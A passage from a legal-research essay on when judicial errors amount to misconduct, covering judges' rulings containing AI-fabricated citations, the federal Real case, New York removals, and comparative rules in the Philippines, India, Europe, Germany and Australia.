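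Under an objective test, a commission could reasonably find that issuing a ruling with invented evidence is obviously and seriously wrong. It is harder to decide whether the error was egregious. Nobody went to jail or lost a home, and the judges withdrew the rulings within a day of the lawyers' objections, although Neals's ruling had stood for more than three weeks. A tribunal that followed *Bailey* would probably find no egregious error. Grassley made the best argument for a stricter view. He argued that the parties in both cases had the money and legal talent to catch the mistakes. A poor litigant without a lawyer might never have found them. The limited harm was therefore partly luck, and a commission that wants to prevent future cases should also consider the harm the same carelessness could have caused.

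A subjective test would probably protect both judges. Both say the rulings went out by mistake, and nothing in their letters suggests that either knew about the false material beforehand. Discipline for bad faith would require evidence that a judge issued a draft he knew was unchecked.

The strongest case for misconduct concerns what Wingate did afterwards. "Clerical" normally describes slips such as a wrong date or a misspelt name, not four non-existent declarations. Above the Law's *Judges Admit the Obvious, Concede AI Used for Hallucinated Opinions* (2025) suggested that the judges had used the label in good faith to shield junior staff. Wingate could have withheld the clerk's name and still told the parties that a draft containing false material had gone out unreviewed. His letter does not reveal when he learned of the AI use. If he knew by August 1, his refusal to explain was misleading,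 and a commission could examine it without questioning his view of the Mississippi law. If he did not know, he had refused to explain something he had not properly investigated.

The backdating matters for the same reason. Wingate replied that docket notes preserved an accurate history by recording the removal of the first order and its replacement on July 23. The notes weaken any claim that he tried to hide the replacement, but he did not explain the date on the new order.

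Neals has a better record on candour. He withdrew his ruling within a day of the lawyers' letter and acknowledged the withdrawal in the new opinion. He did not explain the cause until a senator asked, which was unhelpful to the parties but not a false statement.

Neither the judges' letters nor Grassley's statements mention a misconduct complaint. That does not rule one out, since the dismissal of the Justice Department's complaint about Judge Boasberg took about six weeks to become public.

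### State cases and a New York bill

More rulings of this kind are likely. *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, a 2026 article in the Queens Daily Eagle, cites a Northwestern University survey, released in March 2026, in which more than 60 percent of responding federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and about 22 percent used such tools weekly or daily. It also reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted issuing fictitious citations generated by AI.

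A California court commissioner, now a judge, approved an order containing fake AI citations (Daily Journal, *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*, 2026). An appeals court fined a lawyer in the case $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated decisions. False material can therefore reach a ruling through a lawyer's papers even if nobody in the judge's chambers uses AI, and a judge who signs without checking contributes to the error.

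A litigant who sues the judge for damages is unlikely to succeed. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (August 2026) reported a decision that judicial immunity covers a judge accused of leaving an order entirely to AI. A conduct commission may therefore be the only body that can hold such a judge personally accountable.

New York may make that easier. In November 2026 State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would make "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order misconduct. The state's conduct commission would decide how far the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey said it would be the first such law in the country and planned to push to pass it in 2027.

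Under the bill, the commission would not have to decide whether a fabricated citation is egregious enough to count as misconduct. The judge's degree of blame would still matter, but mainly for the sanction. As the newspaper describes it, though, the bill covers citations to statutes and case law that do not exist. Wingate's order also contained invented parties and witness declarations, and Neals's contained false quotations attributed to real cases. Unless the final wording is broader, a New York judge who made those mistakes could still argue that the new rule did not apply to them.

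## How many errors make a pattern

Some judges repeat the same mistake for years without making one grave enough for discipline by itself. Several disciplinary systems let a commission act on the repetition, which their rules call a pattern or practice, but they use it in two ways. The federal judiciary treats repeated errors as evidence of the judge's intent, and must still find that he departed from the law on purpose. One federal judge escaped discipline for rulings spread over twenty years. New York treats a pattern of basic errors as misconduct even if the judge was only careless, and a judge there lost his office over five cases from a single year.

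### Judge Real's rulings without reasons

The federal judge was Manuel Real, who joined the district court in Los Angeles in 1966. *Critics want to bench Judge Manuel L. Real* (Williams, 2009) reported that in some years his reversal rate was as high as ten times the average for federal district judges. Appeals courts had also taken at least ten cases away from him, which seldom happens to a judge even once. He also had admirers. He ordered the desegregation of Pasadena's public schools in 1970, and ABA Journal's *Real Trouble* described him as a compassionate judge who personally monitored people he had put on probation.

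In 2004 Stephen Yagman, a civil-rights lawyer whom Real had once fined $250,000, filed a misconduct complaint. He accused Real of defying the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and of exceeding his jurisdiction. A special committee of judges held a two-day hearing in November 2006 and found no basis for most of the complaint. It kept open only the question of whether Real regularly failed to give reasons for rulings when the law or a higher court required them.

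The duty mattered most in sentencing. For much of Real's career, federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines or state why they were departing from them. They also had to rule on objections to the presentence report, in which a probation officer sets out the facts about an offender and recommends a sentence. If the judge says nothing, an appeals court often cannot tell whether he made a mistake, so it sends the case back and the parties pay for more proceedings.

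In February 2007 Real wrote that his failure "in some cases" to state adequate reasons had caused litigants expense and delay, and promised to use his best efforts in the future. The special committee stopped investigating, and the following month the Ninth Circuit's judicial council reprimanded him privately. Yagman thought this too lenient and petitioned the Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability.

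As a result, the committee vacated the reprimand in January 2008 for lack of willfulness. It treated the failure to explain a single decision as a question about that decision's merits, since litigants regularly raise it on appeal. A pattern of such failures could be misconduct, but only if the judge was deliberately disregarding the law. Real did not admit this in his letter, and the committee noted that he seemed to acknowledge only that other judges had called his behaviour misconduct.

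Yagman's complaint about the sanction also had some success. The same council had recently publicly punished Real over a bankruptcy case in which he had communicated privately with one side. The committee wrote that if Real had willfully failed to give his reasons, the council should consider publicly reprimanding him and temporarily assigning him no new cases.

### Two thresholds for willfulness

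The committee defined willfulness as an "arbitrary and intentional departure from prevailing law", made because the judge disagrees with that law or is willfully indifferent to it. The evidence must be clear and convincing. A judge who forgets or misunderstands a requirement does not meet this definition.

Judges rarely admit to such a departure, so the committee explained when a pattern of cases could prove it. If the only evidence is that the judge often gave no reasons when the law seemed to require them, the failure must be "virtually habitual". If an appeals court had sent cases back with orders to give reasons and the judge still gave none, "a substantial number" of cases may be enough. The second threshold is lower because a judge can hardly overlook a requirement that a higher court has pointed out to him. The committee gave no figure for either threshold.

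It also left open whether an order to explain one sentence counted as a warning about other sentences. When the matter returned to the special committee, its members decided that it did, which was the stricter reading for Real. They therefore looked for failures in later cases of the same type as well as in the case that had been sent back.

The 2008 standard still applies. In December 2025 Chief Judge Sutton, acting for the Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit, called it a "high bar" when he dismissed James Fitzpatrick's complaint about Judge Boasberg. Fitzpatrick had cited no law then in force that Boasberg's restraining orders violated. He had also objected to secrecy orders that Boasberg allegedly signed for subpoenas in a criminal investigation, but did not show that Boasberg had intentionally flouted precedent.

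### From 80 cases to 12

The special committee had searched appeals from 1986 to 2006 and found 80 cases that might involve missing reasons. It dropped more than half under the new standard and added a few others, which left 38 cases, 34 criminal and four civil. It went through them one by one at a hearing in June 2008. Real attended with his lawyer but chose not to testify, so the judges had to infer his state of mind from documents.

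They excluded cases on three grounds, which the Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability later approved:

- Real had given reasons, even if the appeals court found them inadequate.
- The law or the appeals court's order did not clearly require reasons.
- The record suggested a justification for the ruling, so Real might have assumed that the parties understood it.

The first two grounds removed half of the criminal cases outright. The third was harder to apply.

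| Why the special committee set criminal cases aside | Cases | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The law was unclear after the Supreme Court cast doubt on the sentencing guidelines in 2004 | 6 | 28 |
| The law was unclear for sentences after a breach of probation | 3 | 25 |
| Real gave some reasons | 8 | 17 |
| Real had evidently followed the presentence report | 8 | 9 |
| Real imposed the wrong sentence by mistake and tried to correct it | 1 | 8 |

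*Khachatrian* is an example of the cases in which Real followed the presentence report. The Ninth Circuit vacated the sentence because Real had not said whether the defendant deserved a reduction for accepting responsibility. When the case returned to him, Real pointed out that the report he had relied on already included the reduction. He expressly adopted its findings and imposed the same sentence. The appeal would have been unnecessary if he had said this the first time.

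The special committee described the last eight failures as "clearly in violation of an established requirement" and arguably deliberate. But it saw a possible justification in each record, so it did not find any single failure willful. It also decided that eight cases in twenty years, taken together, were not a substantial number.

This reasoning is hard to follow. If a discernible justification shows that a failure was innocent, the last eight should have dropped out too. If a justification leaves that question open, the eight cases in which Real followed the presentence report belong in the count, which would then be 16. The groups seem to differ in how easily a reader could guess his reasons. The special committee itself attributed all 17 failures to an attitude that was "inattentive or negligently indifferent", but the standard requires willful indifference.

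The four civil cases involved direct or nearly direct orders from an appeals court. In one, Real had awarded the city of Hemet about $22,000 in legal fees after the city defeated a lawsuit over police violence. The Ninth Circuit told him that if he awarded fees again, he had to give reasons and use the standard method of calculation. He awarded $15,000, writing that the claims had no basis and that the amount was reasonable. The Ninth Circuit reversed him again and gave the case to another judge because he had ignored its instructions. The special committee thought this came close to misconduct but counted his remark about the claims as a reason. It found that the other three cases also contained some explanation or lacked a clear requirement, and that four cases were too few to show a pattern anyway.

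The judicial council dismissed the complaint in November 2008, although it was "troubled" by Real's failure to give reasons and his "obduracy" in carrying out the appeals court's directions. Yagman petitioned again, and the Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability upheld the dismissal in April 2010. The committee also put Real on notice that he must give reasons whenever the law required them, so a future council "would no longer need to seek a pattern", and any further failure might by itself be clear and convincing evidence of willfulness.

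The committee already had an example of what it was warning against. A few months after his February 2007 promise, Real had refused to certify a group of plaintiffs for a settlement, with what the Ninth Circuit called "almost no analysis". The committee mentioned this in a footnote but did not reopen the question of whether his earlier failures were willful.

### New York's pattern of fundamental error

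The New York Court of Appeals removed Robert Reeves, a family-court judge in Rensselaer County, from office in *In re Reeves* (1984). Over three years, he had failed in 34 cases to tell people about their right to a lawyer or a hearing. He had also failed to require sworn financial statements in 28 cases and had issued orders in seven cases against people over whom his court had no jurisdiction.

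Reeves argued that these were legal errors that an appeal could correct. New York's highest court replied that a repeated failure to tell litigants their rights is "serious misconduct". Transcripts of other hearings showed that Reeves knew how to do it properly. The court did not decide why he had neglected it in these cases, but suggested that the cause might be "carelessness or laziness". The special committee attributed a similar attitude to Real, but the New York court did not accept it as an excuse.

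The Court of Appeals removed Reeves for his errors and for telling a clerk to falsify a report by crossing out the 60 oldest unfinished cases. Two of its seven judges would have censured him instead, so the decision does not establish that the court would have removed him for carelessness alone.

The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Jung (State Commn. on Jud. Conduct)* (2008) is a clearer example. David Jung, a family-court judge in Fulton County, jailed five parents in 2005 after denying them a hearing, a lawyer or both. Four of the cases resulted from two rules he had followed for years. One was that prisoners had to ask the court to bring them to their hearings, although this wasn't written on the summons and nobody at the jail told them. The other was that people had to apply for a public defender within two weeks of their first appearance, no matter how far off the hearing was.

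Angelic Constantino was in jail in another county when Jung held her custody hearing. A lawyer told him where she was, but he dismissed this as hearsay. In her absence, he took away her custody rights and sentenced her to six months. He later said prisoners could learn of his rule by "word of mouth". When Karrie Foote, who could barely read, asked him for a lawyer, he told her it was "too late". She spent nearly two months in jail before another court released her.

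After higher courts ruled for Constantino and Foote, Jung slightly changed the first rule and, in response to the second decision, announced that he would stop holding the hearings at which people like Foote had asked for lawyers. He also testified that he would not have handled any of the five cases differently. Jung was not hiding a bad motive and seems to have believed that his rules were lawful, but the Court of Appeals unanimously removed him because it concluded that his refusal to abandon them made him unfit for office.

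The New York Court of Appeals relied on both decisions in 2018 when it removed Terrence O'Connor, a civil-court judge in Queens. O'Connor had repeatedly ordered people to pay the other side's legal fees without giving them a chance to respond. He had also dismissed two cases after striking out testimony because the lawyers said "okay" when a witness answered. He called these errors harmless, but the court contrasted them with a 1977 case in which a judge sentenced a defendant without his lawyer, then noticed the mistake and corrected it the same day. Nobody had corrected O'Connor's errors, and the parties were left with the results.

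O'Connor also insulted lawyers and repeatedly failed to appear before the commission investigating him. He argued that if he had cooperated, he would have faced no more than a censure. The court judged his conduct as a whole, so it did not say whether he was right. It added that errors may be misconduct even when they do not affect a fundamental right, particularly if the judge willfully disregards the proper administration of justice.

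New York also counts errors in routine sentencing. According to the National Center for State Courts, the state's commission found in 2014 that Judge Piraino had imposed unlawful fines or surcharges in more than 94 cases. He had more than twenty years of legal experience and could have found the correct amounts in a sentencing chart. Some amounts were above the legal maximum and others below the minimum, which suggests he was careless rather than trying to be harsh or lenient. The commission did not accept carelessness as an excuse.

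New York's commission said in the case of Edward Burke, the judge who kept setting excessive fines after a clerk told him the maximum, that it does not treat every repeated error as misconduct. But it can discipline a judge without proving that he meant to disobey. Arizona's conduct code has a similar rule. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct's *Disposition of Complaint 25-354* (2025), which dismissed a complaint about a single ruling, quotes the rule as covering "a pattern of legal error or an intentional disregard of the law". Under that wording, a pattern of error can be misconduct even if the judge did not intend to disregard the law.

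### What goes into the count

How many errors a commission counts depends first on which ones it groups together. The special committee investigating Judge Real counted only his failures to give reasons. It separately considered a discrimination case in which the Ninth Circuit had ordered a new trial because Real wrongly excluded evidence. At the second trial he admitted the evidence but severely restricted it, and the appeals court took the case away from him. The committee found five more cases in which he had allegedly failed to follow the Ninth Circuit's directions, but decided they were too different to form a pattern.

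They differed in subject, but a category such as "resisting an appeals court's instructions" would have covered all of them, along with at least some of the civil cases about reasons. That category fits the definition of willfulness better, since it concerns the judge's attitude to the law and not the type of document he failed to produce. But with a broad enough category, a commission can make a pattern out of the unrelated mistakes of any judge who has served for forty years. The commission should be able to name one rule or instruction that the judge disregarded each time, or one habit that explains the errors.

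Whether errors form a pattern also depends on how many opportunities the judge had to make them. Real argued that he had decided more than 33,000 cases, including over 3,500 criminal ones. The special committee did not verify these figures but relied on the general point that he had decided a large number of cases. Eight failures in 3,500 cases would be about one in 440, which is far from habitual.

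That rate is misleading, because the 3,500 cases covered his forty years as a judge and the search covered only twenty. The search also depended on appeals. If Real gave no reasons and nobody appealed, the case counted toward the 3,500 but not toward the failures. To find out whether the failure was habitual, the special committee could have read the transcripts of a random sample of sentencing hearings at which the law required reasons.

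New York's court did not calculate an error rate for Reeves or Jung. It had little need of one for Jung, because he had described his rules himself. A judge who applies an unlawful rule to everyone wrongs each person it affects, so a few cases are enough to show how the rule works. Reeves's omissions were scattered, so the lack of a total number of cases matters. Thirty-four failures in 50 cases would suggest that he had given up on the requirement, while 34 in several thousand might be lapses on busy days.

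The choice of period can help or hurt a judge. The special committee treated twenty years as a reason to think eight cases were few. But a fault that persists for twenty years, despite repeated reversals, is in one way worse than several errors in a single month. Long periods also include changes in the law, as the six sentences from 2004 to 2007 show. It is better to divide the period at each change in the law and each warning, and to look at what the judge did afterwards.

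Warnings often reduce the number of errors that a commission needs, although the cases do not form a neat scale.

| Judge | Errors | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, federal | 12 rulings left after the exclusions, over about 20 years | Appeals court orders | No misconduct |
| Burke, New York | More than 200 excessive fines in just over two years | The court clerk's advice | Censure, partly for other conduct |
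| Goldman, Nevada | Misuse of the contempt power in six cases | Binding decisions reversing his contempt rulings | Removal |
| Temperato, New York | A defective eviction judgment and warrant | A private letter about the same statute, a month earlier | Public admonition |

Most of Burke's fines were $200 instead of $150, according to 27east's *Southampton Town Justice Censured By State Commission On Judicial Conduct*, so the harm to each driver was small. Temperato repeated a mistake only once, and he was not a lawyer. The commission in his case thought that an isolated mistake might not have mattered, but that he should have reread the statute after receiving the letter.

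A judge's response to a warning can also help a court decide whether the judge can stay in office. In Jung's case, the higher courts ruled against him after he had jailed the five parents, so their decisions could not prove what he knew in 2005. But his response to those decisions was evidence of what he would do next.

### Whether any judge could meet the federal standard

Arthur Hellman, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh who studies judicial ethics, thought the outcome showed that the federal standard was almost impossible to meet. If Real did not meet it, he told Williams, "then probably no federal judge ever will". Hellman knew of no sitting judge whom appeals courts had removed from more cases.

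The number of cases taken away from Real supports this less than it appears to. Appeals courts removed him from cases for several reasons, including biased rulings on evidence and disparaging remarks, but the special committee was counting cases in which he had failed to give reasons for his decisions. Six of his reversals during the investigation sent the case to a new judge but did not involve that failure. Hellman's criticism is stronger if he meant that the investigation was too narrow, because a record like Real's could contain serious misconduct without enough errors of any single type to show a pattern.

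The Judicial Conference committee had defended its high threshold by saying that judges need "breathing room". The six sentences Real imposed from 2004 to 2007 support that argument. The Supreme Court had just unsettled the law, and several of the transcripts show Real trying to follow it. A council that only compared his rulings with later decisions would have punished him for failing to predict those decisions.

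The defence is less persuasive for the 17 sentences where the law clearly required reasons and Real gave none. A judge who must explain a sentence is still free to choose it, and in *Khachatrian* Real gave the required reasons and changed nothing else. The Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability answered that the merits of a decision and the reasons for it are often inseparable. An investigator who asked whether a judge's reasons were good enough would indeed soon be reviewing the ruling, but anyone can check from a transcript whether the judge gave any reasons, so the Committee's point is a poor argument for excusing a judge who gave none.

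The exclusion for discernible justifications also favours judges who say little. Investigators who read the whole file can find some justification for most sentences, and they then assume the judge had thought of it. There was some reason to doubt this in Real's case, because Williams reported that he had answered requests to explain his rulings with "because I said so", which sounds more like refusal than forgetfulness. But she did not connect the remark to any of the 38 cases, so it could not have proved willfulness in them.

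The federal threshold looks stranger when compared with the sanctions. Only Congress can remove a district judge, by impeachment, so the worst Real faced from a judicial council was a public reprimand and some time without new cases. New York's court can end a judge's career, yet it requires less proof of intent. The best justification for the difference is that the Constitution gives federal judges life tenure so that they can decide without fear, and the committee warned that disciplining them for their rulings would raise constitutional questions. This supports caution about disciplining a judge for how he reads the law, but it is little reason to protect one who knows he has to explain his rulings and does not bother.

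Hellman's prediction was still too sweeping, because after the 2010 warning a single further case might have been enough to find misconduct by Real. A federal judge can therefore meet the standard, but perhaps only after a first proceeding has failed. That proceeding took six years from Yagman's complaint to the warning, and the Ninth Circuit had spent much longer than that telling Real to give reasons. New York's commission achieved the same thing with a private letter to Temperato. A similar letter to Real after his second or third reversal would have made his next failure to give reasons much harder to excuse, without dictating his decision in any case.

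## Where other countries draw the line

Other countries differ from one another even more than New York differs from the American federal courts. The Philippines punishes judges for not knowing a basic rule, while in Australia a person unlawfully jailed by a judge cannot sue the judge, even if the judge acted with malice.

The table starts with the system that requires the least fault. The comparison is rough because the consequences differ. The German rule concerns a crime, while the Australian rule concerns damages. Both countries also have disciplinary procedures for judges.

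| System | Fault required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Not knowing a basic rule | Discipline on a serious charge |
| India | Dishonesty, favouritism or recklessness; an older list adds negligence | Discipline; for other errors, a note in the judge's service record |
| Council of Europe | Gross negligence or malice | Discipline or civil liability; criminal liability only for malice |
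| Germany | A conscious and serious departure from the law | A criminal conviction and loss of office |
| Australia | No degree of fault is enough for damages | Appeal, discipline, removal and perhaps a voluntary payment by the government |

### The Philippines: ignorance as an offence

In the Philippines, the offence is called gross ignorance of the law. Chief Justice Panganiban (2006) explained in *Imelda S. Enriquez, Complainant, vs. Judge Anacleto L. Caminade, Respondent* that a judge commits it by being unfamiliar with a legal principle that is "sufficiently basic and elementary".

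In July 2000, a judge in the Philippines imposed four months in jail for contempt on people who had disobeyed a municipal court's injunction. The rule allowed at most one month in jail, a fine of up to 5,000 pesos, or both. The Court of Appeals corrected the penalty in 2006. Three years later, the Office of the Court Administrator, which reviews complaints against judges, called the rule "plain and simple" and recommended fining the judge 25,000 pesos. The Supreme Court agreed that the judge had shown gross ignorance. Under Minnesota's test, discipline would also have required an aggravating factor.

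The court quickly inferred that the rule was elementary because it was clear, but a clear rule is not always elementary. The maximum penalty for contempt of a municipal court is easy to understand once looked up, yet a competent judge might not know it by heart. The judge's real fault was probably not looking it up before jailing someone.

Each error can be an offence in itself, so a commission does not need to show a pattern of errors. According to the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the Office of the Court Administrator recommended finding Judge Jesus Mupas guilty of three counts, including one for a temporary restraining order and one for taking up a petition in a different case. In another matter, the Supreme Court found multiple counts against a Judge Salvador, who had kept presiding over cases after his chosen retirement date.

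Philippine case law also contains a stricter test. When it disciplined a Judge Omelio, the Supreme Court of the Philippines called it "well-settled" that an error must come with bad faith, dishonesty, hatred or a similar motive for a judge to be disciplined. Omelio had refused to obey an appeals court's order to stop enforcing certain writs, and had defended himself by citing a provision that did not apply. His defiance made a motive easy to infer. The contempt case is harder to fit under this test, because the court's reasoning there relied on how plain the rule was. The two approaches are compatible only if ignorance of an elementary rule counts as fault by itself and the motive requirement applies only to other errors.

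The Philippine approach protects litigants from judges who sincerely believe in a wrong rule because they never learned the right one. But it leaves it uncertain which rules are basic, because a disciplinary body decides that after the judge has got one wrong. A charge of gross ignorance is also easy to add to a complaint about a ruling. *Bloomberry Resorts and Hotels, Inc. v. Hon. Brigido Artemon M. Luna II* (Hernando, 2024) describes a company that accused a judge of gross ignorance, bias and gross misconduct over one criminal case and asked the court to dismiss him and take away his retirement benefits.

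All these cases arose under older rules. A new code of judicial conduct and accountability took effect on December 21, 2025, and also applies to pending cases, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *A.M. No. RTJ-25-112* (2026).

### India: a wrong order is not enough

Nirbhay Singh Suliya had been a judge in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh for almost 27 years when the state removed him in 2014 over four bail orders. India's Supreme Court cleared him on January 5, 2026. In *Nirbhay Singh Suliya versus State of Madhya Pradesh & Anr*, Justice Viswanathan (2026) describes how little evidence there was against him.

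A local man had complained that Suliya was taking bribes through his stenographer to grant bail in cases involving 50 litres or more of illegal liquor. The complaint named no particular order. Investigators went through Suliya's bail decisions and found that he had granted bail several times without mentioning section 59-A of the state's liquor law, which sets two special conditions for bail. He had cited the section in 14 orders refusing bail, so he evidently knew about it. He was charged with applying a corrupt double standard. The charge listed five orders as grants of bail, although he had refused bail in one of them.

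The complainant never testified. A court clerk called to support the charge said he had never heard the stenographer offer to arrange anything with the judge. The prosecutor in all 18 cases testified for Suliya, saying that the grants were proper and explaining that five of the refusals had come early in the police investigation. At least one grant came after the police had filed charges, and the orders also gave other reasons, such as that the accused were farmers unlikely to flee. The inquiry officer still found the charge proved.

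Viswanathan held that no reasonable person could have reached that conclusion. Suliya's other orders showed that he knew about section 59-A, but not why he had left it out. He may have forgotten it, or thought his reasons were enough. The court warned that it would be a "dangerous proposition" to treat every order that omits the relevant statute as dishonest. It did not decide whether the four grants met the special conditions, which it did not need to do to rule on misconduct.

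The result follows from earlier decisions that separate the correctness of an order from the conduct of the judge, but those decisions protect judges less than this case suggests. In *K.K. Dhawan* (1993), about an official who had made nine tax assessments, the Supreme Court listed grounds for discipline that include recklessness, negligence and leaving out statutory conditions. Suliya's omission arguably fits the last ground. Viswanathan replied that the list was not an absolute rule and that the facts must suggest something other than "an honest exercise of judicial power".

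Some other errors still go on a judge's record. The High Courts hear appeals from trial judges and also control their careers. In *Krishna Prasad Verma* (2019), the Supreme Court told them that when a judge departs from settled law without any sign of outside influence, they should put the order in the judge's service record and may consider it when deciding on promotion. If the judge keeps making wrong orders, they can retire the judge early.

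This lets India respond to incompetence without accusing a judge of dishonesty, but it also allows serious consequences without the protections of a disciplinary hearing. A trial judge who wants promotion may learn to avoid whatever the High Court dislikes, which judicial independence should prevent. ThePrint's *What's the link between 'lurking fear' in courts & bail* reported that the Supreme Court had linked bail decisions to fear in the trial courts. A judge who refuses bail is unlikely to face a bribery complaint from the accused's opponents, so a frightened judge will refuse it too often.

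Viswanathan also urged the High Courts to act against people who make false complaints, if necessary by prosecuting them for contempt of court. That could protect honest judges, but it may also silence people who have a genuine suspicion but little proof. Suliya never returned to the bench. More than eleven years after his removal, the court treated him as having served until retirement age and ordered full back pay with 6 percent interest.

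### The Council of Europe: malice and gross negligence

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights organisation, recommends that its member states not hold judges civilly or disciplinarily liable for how they interpret the law, assess facts or weigh evidence, "except in cases of malice and gross negligence" (*Judges*, 2010, paragraph 66). Under the same recommendation, judges should face criminal liability for these decisions only if they acted with malice. States do not have to adopt it.

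Gross negligence is a failure of care far more serious than an ordinary slip. Unlike the Philippine offence, it depends on how the judge worked as well as on which rule he got wrong. A judge who researched an elementary point but misunderstood it might not be found grossly negligent, while one who jailed somebody without opening the file would be. South Africa has a similar threshold in binding law. According to Daily Maverick (2025), a complainant there must prove wilfulness or gross negligence, and also that the conduct was incompatible with judicial office or harmed the courts' integrity.

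In December 2024 the Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, issued an opinion on discipline, CCJE (2024), that makes an exception for "malice, wilful default or serious misconduct" and extends the protection to judges who depart from established case law. The opinion drops gross negligence from the list without explaining why, although it cites paragraph 66 as support. The exception for "serious misconduct" is also circular, because the rule is meant to establish when a ruling counts as misconduct. Gross carelessness might still count as serious misconduct, since the opinion includes competence and diligence among the values that discipline can protect.

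The opinion is more useful on procedure, where the CCJE recommends that states reject complaints that are only about a decision, define the grounds for discipline as specifically as possible, and consider how a sanction might intimidate other judges. It also wants any measure with the same effect as a disciplinary sanction to carry the same safeguards. Under that principle, India would probably have to give judges a full hearing before retiring them early for repeated errors.

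A word like "gross" gives a judge little protection if the disciplinary body can apply it to any view it disagrees with. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Armenia's disciplinary committee accused a judge in June 2011 of gross violations of criminal procedure and judicial ethics. He objected that a difference of opinion was no reason to punish a judge. The Council of Justice heard him on June 24 and recommended his dismissal the same day.

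Unlike the recommendation, the European Convention on Human Rights is binding. In *Case of Ovcharenko and Kolos v. Ukraine* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had violated two dismissed judges' rights to a fair hearing and to respect for private life. The court awarded no damages because it considered its finding sufficient redress for the non-financial harm and rejected the judges' claim for financial loss.

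### Germany: perverting justice

German court presidents can supervise how judges organise their work but not how they decide cases. The main exception is section 339 of the criminal code, which makes it a crime (*Rechtsbeugung*, or perversion of justice) for a judge to bend the law for or against a party. A conviction automatically ends the judge's career.

The most prominent recent case concerned a family judge in Weimar who opposed the pandemic rules. The Federal Court of Justice, in BGH (2024), recounts how he created the case he wanted to decide. By late February 2021 he had decided to stop schools from requiring masks, distancing and rapid tests, and to publish the ruling to put pressure on other courts. His court assigned cases by surname, so he had acquaintances look for families whose names began with the letters assigned to him. He began emailing sympathetic scientists from his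 private address before there was any case.

On March 13 a mother filled in a template for a child-protection petition. A doctor acquainted with the judge had advised her not to mention that he was sympathetic, so that nobody could have him disqualified for bias. The judge corrected the petition himself, because the template cited another state's rules and still contained a different child's name. The mother put it in the court's letterbox two days later. The judge appointed three critics of the pandemic rules as experts and chose a lawyer who had been promoting such petitions to represent the children.

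The state of Thuringia asked for an extension until April 13 to respond. The judge did not answer, and on April 8 he signed an order covering every pupil at two schools. It ran to 192 pages, of which 174 set out the facts, mostly by reproducing the experts' reports. He had not heard the two children, the other pupils or the other parents. A higher court set the order aside five weeks later because family courts had no jurisdiction over the matter.

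In August 2023 a court in Erfurt gave him a two-year suspended prison sentence. He appealed, as did the prosecutors, who objected to the sentence. The BGH rejected both appeals on November 20, 2024.

Its test has an objective and a subjective part. The breach, which can be procedural, must be elementary and must at least create a concrete danger of a wrong decision for or against a party. The judge must also have accepted that his legal position might be untenable, which requires less than certainty and resembles the "conscious disregard" that counts as bad faith in California. He must have known that the rule he broke was fundamental, and it is no defence that he wanted to do justice.

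The BGH accepted, in the judge's favour, that family courts can open child-protection cases on their own initiative and that judges may help people put a petition into proper form. But it held that such help, and any view the judge had already formed, must appear in the file so that the other side can challenge his impartiality. The judge had hidden both, and this, together with his choice of experts and his failure to hear the people affected, made the breach elementary.

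The defence had also asked the trial court to hear experts on whether masks were effective or harmful. The court refused because the charge would stand even if the order had been right about masks, and the BGH agreed. Almost all of the charge would also have passed the American check, which screens out complaints about the merits of a decision.

His lawyer, Strate, filed a constitutional complaint arguing that the conviction violated the ban on arbitrary treatment (Strate, 2025). The Federal Constitutional Court disposed of the complaint on June 5, 2025, without giving reasons, according to a published record of the BGH ruling.

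Germany's approach lets judges interpret the law very freely and gives an accused judge the protections of a criminal trial, but it works badly for faults of middling seriousness. Even gross carelessness does not amount to the crime, and because a conviction ends a judge's career, courts have a reason to interpret the offence narrowly. According to a legal commentary quoted by the German parliament's research service in Bundestag (2023), most deliberate violations involve procedures that judges know are indefensible but use to save work or to reach a result they think just. Lawyers disagree about whether section 339 covers these violations.

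### Australia: what remains after immunity

In December 2018 Judge Salvatore Vasta jailed a man for contempt during the man's property dispute with his wife. The man, called Stradford in the High Court of Australia's *Queensland v Mr Stradford (a pseudonym)* (2025), had no lawyer. Vasta had ordered him to produce financial documents, and Stradford said he had handed over all he could. Another judge, Turner, then scheduled a contempt hearing, although nobody had filed a contempt application. Vasta wrongly believed Turner had already found Stradford in contempt (Davison and Manera, 2025).

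Vasta said he hoped Stradford had brought his toothbrush, and dismissed his explanation as "rubbish". Stradford's wife said repeatedly that she did not want him in prison. Vasta sentenced him to twelve months, with release after five. Stradford experienced violence and suicidal thoughts in custody. He found a lawyer, and after six days Vasta suspended the order, conceding that he might have been wrong about Turner's finding. An appeals court set the sentence aside in February 2019, calling it an "affront to justice".

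Stradford then sued and at first won $309,000, according to AAP's *Immunity dilemma for High Court over judge's error*. Vasta personally owed $50,000 of this as punishment. In February 2025 the High Court of Australia overturned the award. It agreed that the imprisonment order was invalid, but held that judges at every level are immune from suit for anything they do, even maliciously, in performing or purporting to perform their judicial function. Stradford could not recover damages from the guards, the police or the prison service either, because the order and warrant had looked valid to them.

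The justices said that someone in Stradford's position is left with an appeal or another challenge to the order, and whatever disciplinary or removal process applies to the judge. The government may also make an "act of grace" payment, but it does not have to. Stradford's appeal succeeded, but only after his release. Removal is unlikely, because the Australian constitution requires both houses of parliament to request it on the ground of proved misbehaviour or incapacity. *How do we hold judges accountable for a thoroughly unacceptable abuse*, an article in the legal magazine LSJ, concluded that federal judges need a more independent and transparent complaints process.

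The High Court of Australia based judges' immunity on judicial independence and the finality of judgments. Finality was a weak reason in this case, because a higher court had already set the sentence aside and damages would not have reopened the case. Independence is a better reason for barring Stradford from suing Vasta, but it doesn't explain why the public should not pay for a court's unlawful order. The Council of Europe recommendation separates the judge's liability from the state's. Only the state may sue a judge, and only after it has had to pay compensation itself.

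### The Stradford hearing under the other rules

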